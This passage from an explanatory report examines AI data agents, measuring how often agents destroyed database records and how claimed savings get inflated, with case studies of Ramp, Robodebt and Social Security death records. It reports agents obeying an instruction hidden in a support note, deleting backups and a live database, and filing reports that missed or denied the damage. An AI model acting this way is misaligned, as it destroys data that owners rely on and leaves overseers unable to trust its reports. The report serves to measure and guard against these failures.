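| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | – | 6.3% | – |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0.0% |

SQLite has no user accounts to restrict. The first two columns include runs that lost only a backup copy of the orders table, stored next to the live data. These runs made up 215 of the 392 losses with default accounts. In most of them, the user had told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the backup wasn't on the list. In the rest, the agent deleted the copy to save space.

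The restricted account protected that copy on several systems, but on PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse it did almost nothing to prevent the loss of original records. Most of those losses came from deleting or changing rows, which the account still allowed. In a third to just over half of them, the agent had obeyed an instruction hidden in a support note to delete all cancelled orders. On Valkey and Kafka, the restricted account blocked the commands that caused nearly all the losses of original records.

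Cassandra instead did well because it automatically saves a copy before it empties or removes a table. Agents with the default account destroyed protected records in 14.4 percent of runs, but those copies reversed every loss. ClickHouse keeps a removed table for eight minutes by default. Kaya and colleagues tried to recover the tables within seconds, so a bank that noticed the loss the next morning would recover less than these figures suggest.

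A backup also has to be out of the agent's reach. Kaya and colleagues report that a coding agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted a live database and its automatic snapshots in February 2026. The data was restored a day later because Amazon's support staff had another snapshot.

The percentages don't predict what would happen at a bank, because the models were small enough to run on one laptop and the study didn't include any leading model or commercial agent. On Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, the models completed only 8 to 26 percent of ordinary tasks with default accounts. Valkey's losses were partly due to the test's layout, which started every connection in the live data. Repeated runs of a task nearly always ended the same way, so the 432 runs provide much less evidence than 432 independent runs would, and the differences for individual databases are uncertain.

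Most of the damage was also deletion, which is easier to notice than a false merge. In one task, the damage was closer to a silent error. Agents asked to fix a failing revenue report deleted live orders in 19 of 612 runs without touching a protected record. The study's main measure missed all 19 runs, and Kaya and colleagues found them only by reading transcripts and checking the data again.

### When the agent leaves no account of the damage

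Of the main runs, 739 caused damage. Kaya and colleagues used a program to check whether the agent's final report mentioned what had changed, then read the reports the program flagged. In 149 of the 739 runs (20 percent), the agent left no usable account of the damage. In 123 of those, it wrote no report, nearly always because it had reached its limit of 15 turns. In the other 26, it wrote a report but missed or denied the change.

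The true number may be higher, because a report could pass the program's check by naming the damaged table, even if it described the damage wrongly, and nobody reread the reports that passed. The runs without a report are easier to deal with, since software can stop the agent's next job and alert someone whenever a final report is missing. Staff should then start the repair from the database's own log, which records every change whether or not the agent finished its work.

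## Measuring savings and finding what inflates them

The bank bought its agent to save money, but the bank has to pay for reviews, logs and repairs, and the agent's errors do harm even when nobody catches them. Claims about savings often leave out these expenses and the harm. They also tend to compare the agent with a team of people handling every record, which few organisations have ever had.

### Net saving, term by term

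Net saving is the cost the agent avoids, compared with what would otherwise have happened, minus the costs of running it, reviewing its work and living with its errors. For N records,

net saving = N × (qh − a − rv − ec).

Here q is the share of records that people would otherwise have handled, h is the cost of handling a record by hand, and a is the agent's cost per record. People review a share r of the edits at a cost of v each. The agent gets a share e of the edits wrong, and c is the average cost of an error, including the repair.

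Suppose an agent edits 1 million records at $0.05 each, and the same work costs $2 a record by hand:

| Step | Calculation | Saving so far |
|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | 1,000,000 × ($2.00 − $0.05) | $1,950,000 |
| People would have handled only 30% | 300,000 × $2 − $50,000 | $550,000 |
| People review 1% at $5 each | minus 10,000 × $5 | $500,000 |
| 0.5% of the edits are wrong, at $150 each | minus 5,000 × $150 | −$250,000 |

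The second row removes most of the headline saving, because the bank would never have spent that $1.4 million. The cost of the errors then exceeds the saving that remains. The agent breaks even at 3,333 errors, an error rate of about 0.33 percent. In general, the break-even rate is (qh − a − rv) / c.

The 10,000 random reviews would find about 50 errors, and fixing those would save at most $7,500. Their main use is to measure the error rate, but they still leave a margin of error of 0.14 percentage points, so the loss could be anywhere from about $43,000 to $457,000. With 2,000 random reviews, the bank couldn't tell whether it was making or losing money.

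The cost per error is harder to measure than the error rate. Suppose most errors cost $50 but one in 1,000 costs $100,000, perhaps because it leads to a lawsuit. The average is about $150. If the bank works out the cost of the 50 errors its reviewers found, there is a 95 percent chance that none of them is expensive. In that case, the bank would put the average at $50 and report a saving of $250,000 instead of a loss of $250,000.

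### Credit for human errors and extra work

People make errors too, so the calculation should also count the errors the agent prevents. If staff would have got 1 percent of their 300,000 records wrong, the agent prevents 3,000 errors that would have cost $450,000. The result is then a saving of $200,000, and the break-even error rate rises to 0.63 percent.

If staff have the same 0.5 percent error rate as the agent, the credit is only $225,000 and the bank still loses $25,000. The agent makes 5,000 errors where staff would have made 1,500, because it edits more than three times as many records.

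The extra 700,000 edits may also be worth something. Removing duplicates saves postage, for example. If each extra edit is worth 5 cents on average, together they add $35,000, and the $25,000 loss becomes a saving of $10,000. With both credits, the formula is

net saving = N × (qh − a − rv − ec + q × e_h × c + (1 − q) × b),

where e_h is the human error rate and b is the average value of an extra edit. The bank shouldn't set b at $2, because it had the chance to buy those edits for $2 and chose not to.

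### What inflates the figure

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed this problem for workers in general (2026). In one example, a software engineer writes documents and software changes. A document takes an hour with or without AI, while a software change took five hours before AI and now takes one. In a ten-hour day, the engineer used to write five documents and one change, and now writes five of each.

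The work the engineer did in a ten-hour day before AI would take six hours with it, a productivity gain of 67 percent. The work the engineer now does in a day would have taken 30 hours without AI, a gain of 200 percent. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the number of documents times the number of changes, the real gain is 124 percent. METR shows that the gain in value lies between the other two measures when people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI speeds up each task. It calls work that people do only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". Valuing a million edits by the time they would have taken by hand overstates the savings, because it counts Cadillac tasks as work that people would have done anyway.

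Counting edits as benefits also rewards unnecessary work. If a dashboard credits an agent with $2 per edit, it credits the agent with $4 for wrongly merging the Okafor twins' records and later separating them.

The calculation can miss errors or their costs in several ways. If a related AI model grades the edits and catches only 40 percent of the errors, the bank will record an error rate of 0.2 percent instead of 0.5. Some errors harm customers, who spend hours on the phone or are refused a loan, so the bank's accounts may show only $30 of the $150 cost. Errors also surface slowly, so a report after three months might include only a tenth of them.

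Finally, two departments can report the same saving. The data team reports $600,000 of staff time avoided, and the personnel department reports the same $600,000 as salaries for the posts it closed. If the bank closed no posts, the staff time is a saving only if the staff now do other useful work.

Leaving aside the two credits, any one of these mistakes turns the loss of $250,000 into a reported gain:

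| Mistake | Reported saving |
|---|---|
| Pricing all 1 million edits at $2 | $1,150,000 |
| Using a judge that catches 40% of errors | $200,000 |
| Leaving out what errors cost customers | $350,000 |
| Counting only the errors found in three months | $425,000 |
| Counting the avoided staff time twice | $350,000 |

### Ramp's merchant corrections

Ramp, which provides company payment cards, uses an agent to correct the merchant listed for a transaction. If the software has labelled a hotel as an entertainment business, for example, a customer can ask for a correction, and the agent changes the record or rejects the request within ten seconds. Ramp reports that each request used to take hours of staff time and cost hundreds of dollars, and now costs cents. It also reports that, according to an AI judge, the agent improves nearly 99 percent of classifications.

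According to the same post, staff handled only 3 percent of requests in 2023 and 1.5 percent in 2024. If handling a request by hand cost $200, the agent saves an average of $3 per request at the 2024 rate, not $200. Customers whose requests used to go unanswered benefit, but Ramp had not been spending hundreds of dollars on each of them.

The 99 percent covers only the requests that led to a change. The agent rejects one request in four, and the judge found nearly two-thirds of the rejections reasonable. By the judge's verdicts, out of 1,000 requests, the agent improves about 740 records, reasonably rejects about 165 requests, and gets roughly 90 wrong, mostly by rejecting requests it should have accepted.

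The judge also measures improvement "according to the user's request", so it could approve a change that a customer was wrong to ask for. As other signs of success, Ramp reports that fewer than 10 percent of transactions get a second request and that most requests aren't rejected, but customers who gave up don't ask again either. The agent can also edit a merchant record used by the transactions of other customers, who may never notice. Ramp doesn't report how often the judge agrees with people, what an error costs or how much it spent on building the agent.

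Even so, the agent probably saves money. A wrong rejection does little harm compared with the old process, which left nearly all requests unanswered. Bad changes are the harmful errors, and by the judge's estimate they occur in about 0.75 percent of requests. If the agent costs 10 cents per request, it saves money unless a bad change costs more than about $390. If the judge missed most of the bad changes and they were five times as common, the limit would be $77, still high for a wrong merchant name. Ramp also limits which changes the agent can make to important records, and before giving the agent to more customers, it ran tests in which the agent couldn't change anything.

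### Records per minute

Vendors often report speed instead of savings. CluedIn's *How Do AI Agents Reduce Manual Data Stewardship in MDM?* describes two customers of its data-management software. At Komatsu, the software processes about 10 million records a day, and one person oversees work that used to take a full team. At SEGA, agents filled in more than 12,000 properties for about 7,000 games and processed 7,000 records in under a minute.

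These figures cover volume, speed and staffing but not the error rate, the cost or the size of the old team, so nobody can calculate a net saving from them. Processing a record may also mean only reading it. An error rate of one record in 100,000 at Komatsu would mean 100 errors a day. The one overseer, checking a record a minute for eight hours, would see about one record in 21,000.

CluedIn recommends measuring staff hours and data quality before the agent starts, then tracking false merges, reversals and cost per resolved issue. Its own examples fall short of this advice, so a buyer could ask for those numbers from Komatsu and SEGA.

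### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme started in 2015 to recover supposed welfare overpayments. It used simple arithmetic instead of AI, but it shows how a projected saving can become a large loss. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains, the software took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with the income they had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to show that their reports were right or repay part of the benefits.

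Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The software would average her $26,000 over the whole year, so she would seem to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits.

The government unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 526,000 people, according to a Department of Social Services transcript, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. An earlier inquiry report, *Accountability and justice*, puts the figures at A$1.73 billion and about 433,000 people, of whom the government pursued about 381,000 for almost A$752 million.

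The forecasts vary too. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts the expected saving at A$1.5 billion over five years for the whole package of measures that included Robodebt, while The Independent reports that the government promoted the scheme as a way to claw back A$1.7 billion. The costs below come from the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, as the Department of Social Services transcript quotes them, and from a later settlement that SBS reported:

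| Item | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Estimated savings | 406 |
| Cost of setting up, running and winding back the scheme | 971 |
| Net cost, as estimated in 2023 | 565 |
| Further settlement in 2025, including 475 in compensation | 548.5 |
| Net cost including that settlement | about 1,114 |

Officials overstated the scheme's savings, and critics can just as easily overstate its losses. Refunding an unlawful debt returns money the government had collected, so the refund is an extra cost only if the collected money is counted as income. The chapter on costs in the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also covers the class action and the inquiries, so adding those separately could count them twice. According to a summary of the report, the same chapter shows the "unreality" of the scheme's projected savings.

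The scheme's defenders had some evidence. Some people had been overpaid, and everyone had a chance to send in proof of their income. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) notes that about 80 percent of the letters sent in the second half of 2016 eventually led to a debt, and officials denied that the other 20 percent were errors. In April 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded that the scheme followed the law and official policy.

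The 80 percent is poor evidence of accuracy, however, because it counts every debt the department raised, including false ones created by the averaging. In a later phase, about 48 percent of people who got a first letter ended up with no debt. The Ombudsman's conclusion also rested on bad information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the original proposal for the cabinet. It cleared the other four people it investigated.

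A 2015 pilot had already cast doubt on the forecast. About 60 percent of people didn't respond, far more than the budget had assumed, and officials dropped a draft brief about the results. Anyone who calculated the saving in 2017 would still have missed the refunds, because the government didn't agree to them until 2020.

The A$565 million also leaves out the wider harm to the economy and society, which the Royal Commission considered real but didn't try to measure. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after they were pursued under the scheme.

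### Death records at Social Security

In 2025 the US government marked millions of people as dead in the records of the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits. Many deaths were missing from those records. Fox's *Social Security has dead people; very few get benefits* cites a 2023 audit that found 18.9 million entries for people born in 1920 or earlier with no recorded death, when only about 86,000 Americans were that old. According to Slow Boring's *Trump is lying about dead people and Social Security*, 1.7 million of these entries were for people the SSA had already marked as dead under a second Social Security number.

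Elon Musk, who led the government's cost-cutting effort, DOGE, claimed that millions of dead people were still receiving benefits, according to SAN's *‘Dead people database’*. TheBlaze quotes him saying that the surplus of Social Security numbers "might be the biggest fraud in history". DOGE then published a running count of the records it had corrected, which after 11 weeks reached about 12.3 million people listed as aged 120 or over. The final announcement, quoted in Nightingale's *12.3 million names listed as over the age of 120 removed*, gives no dollar figure for savings.

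Any saving in benefits was probably tiny. The SSA has not paid benefits to anyone aged 115 or over since September 2015, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SSA Pushes Back on Claims of Widespread Death Record Fraud*. The agency's acting head also said that people without a recorded death were "not necessarily receiving benefits". Marking a 120-year-old as dead therefore corrects the record but doesn't normally stop a payment.

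The clean-up may still have been worth doing. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information* (2023) had examined the gap and made recommendations. Other agencies and outside organisations use the SSA's death records to prevent fraud, and a dead person's Social Security number is easier to misuse if the records list the person as alive. DOGE also left complicated cases, such as people with two birth dates on file, for later. But anyone claiming a saving would have to estimate how much fraud the corrections prevented, and the count of 12.3 million edits doesn't show that.

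A wrong death record can lead to closed bank accounts, refused credit, trouble finding work and delayed tax refunds, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026). The SSA reported that 12,504 of the 5.6 million deaths recorded in 2025, or 0.22 percent, were wrong. Those 5.6 million can't include all 12.3 million records in the clean-up, so the clean-up's error rate is unknown. Most of the harm from these errors falls on the people wrongly recorded as dead and doesn't appear in the agency's budget.

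The inspector general's office also checked how the SSA had corrected such mistakes between 2020 and 2024. In 78 of 175 randomly chosen cases, staff had not properly documented why they recorded or removed the death. The SSA therefore can't tell which causes are most common, or what it would save by fixing them.

Some death entries were deliberate. The SSA Office of the Inspector General (2025) confirmed that in April 2025 the SSA had added 6,231 noncitizens to its death records on the orders of its acting head. The Department of Homeland Security said they were added because their temporary permission to stay in the country had ended. The SSA reversed the entries in June. A count of edits would have included both the entries and their reversal as work done.

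### Why users misjudge the time they save

Many estimates of savings come from asking staff how much time a tool saves them, which people are bad at judging. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 experienced programmers to list 246 real tasks, then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

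The tools in that trial are long out of date. METR (2026), which also ran the first trial, started a second one in August 2025. The ten programmers who returned took about 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took about 4 percent less. Both margins of error included no change, but METR believes the true gains were probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants left some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. The slowdown in the first trial is therefore no guide to current tools, but it is still good evidence that users can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down.

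People also misjudge AI on very short tasks. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *The efficiency-gain illusion* that people expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task on simple jobs such as arithmetic and spell-checking. It saved 7.5 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance, and on the easiest tasks people took ten seconds longer with AI. AI did make the work feel easier, though by less than people expected. Using AI didn't correct the mistake, since people who had just used it overestimated its speed more than people who had worked alone.

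People in the study predicted the time they would need without AI quite well (99 seconds, against an actual 93.7), but with AI they predicted only about half the time they needed (43.3 seconds, against an actual 86.2). When calculating h, the bank can therefore put some trust in its clerks' estimates of how long a manual merge takes, but it should time the work of checking the agent's merges.

Surveys of how much AI helps workers give very different answers depending on what they ask and whom they ask. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that workers who had used generative AI in the past week saved an average of 3.8 percent of their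 working time. About half saved almost nothing, while a minority reported saving over 20 percent. A company that surveys only its keenest users will overestimate what the rest would save.

### How to test a claim

The bank can test a claimed saving by randomly assigning records to the agent or to the usual process, keeping related records together. If the Okafor twins' records were in different groups, merging them would affect both groups. The trial should also include large, long-standing clusters, because the agent may make more mistakes on them.

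Staff following the usual process have to leave as many records unedited as they normally would, so if they normally skip 70 percent, they should skip 70 percent of their group in the trial. The trial then measures the harm from leftover duplicates directly, and nobody has to guess what the extra edits are worth.

In the second programming trial, participants chose which tasks to submit, and some never finished the ones they had to do without AI. To avoid these problems, the bank should finalize the list of records before assigning them to groups, and count every record in its original group even if nobody finishes the work. It should measure staff time from system logs.

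An independent auditor should hold the list of assignments and choose which records to check. Neither the agent's vendor nor the team that bought the agent should pay the auditor. Reviewers who don't know which group a record came from then judge the sampled records, using evidence from outside the database. As in the earlier comparison of two versions of an agent, distinguishing an error rate of 0.5 percent from one of 1 percent takes about 4,700 reviews in each group. At $5 each, the 9,400 reviews cost $47,000, which is worth paying only if the bank plans to use the agent on far more records than the trial covers.

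The bank should also write down its assumptions before the trial starts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies document the assumptions and data behind similar savings forecasts and give them to the finance department to test. It also recommended that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions.

The last requirement is to wait. Suppose the bank puts 50,000 records in each group, with the same costs as before and a human error rate of 1 percent. Leaving aside the harm from leftover duplicates, the costs after a year would be:

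| Cost | Usual process | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | $30,000 | $2,500 |
| Routine review | – | $2,500 |
| Errors | $22,500 | $37,500 |
| Total | $52,500 | $42,500 |

The agent saves $10,000, or 20 cents per record. If the bank had stopped measuring after a month, when only a tenth of the errors in each group had surfaced, it would have reported a saving of $23,500.
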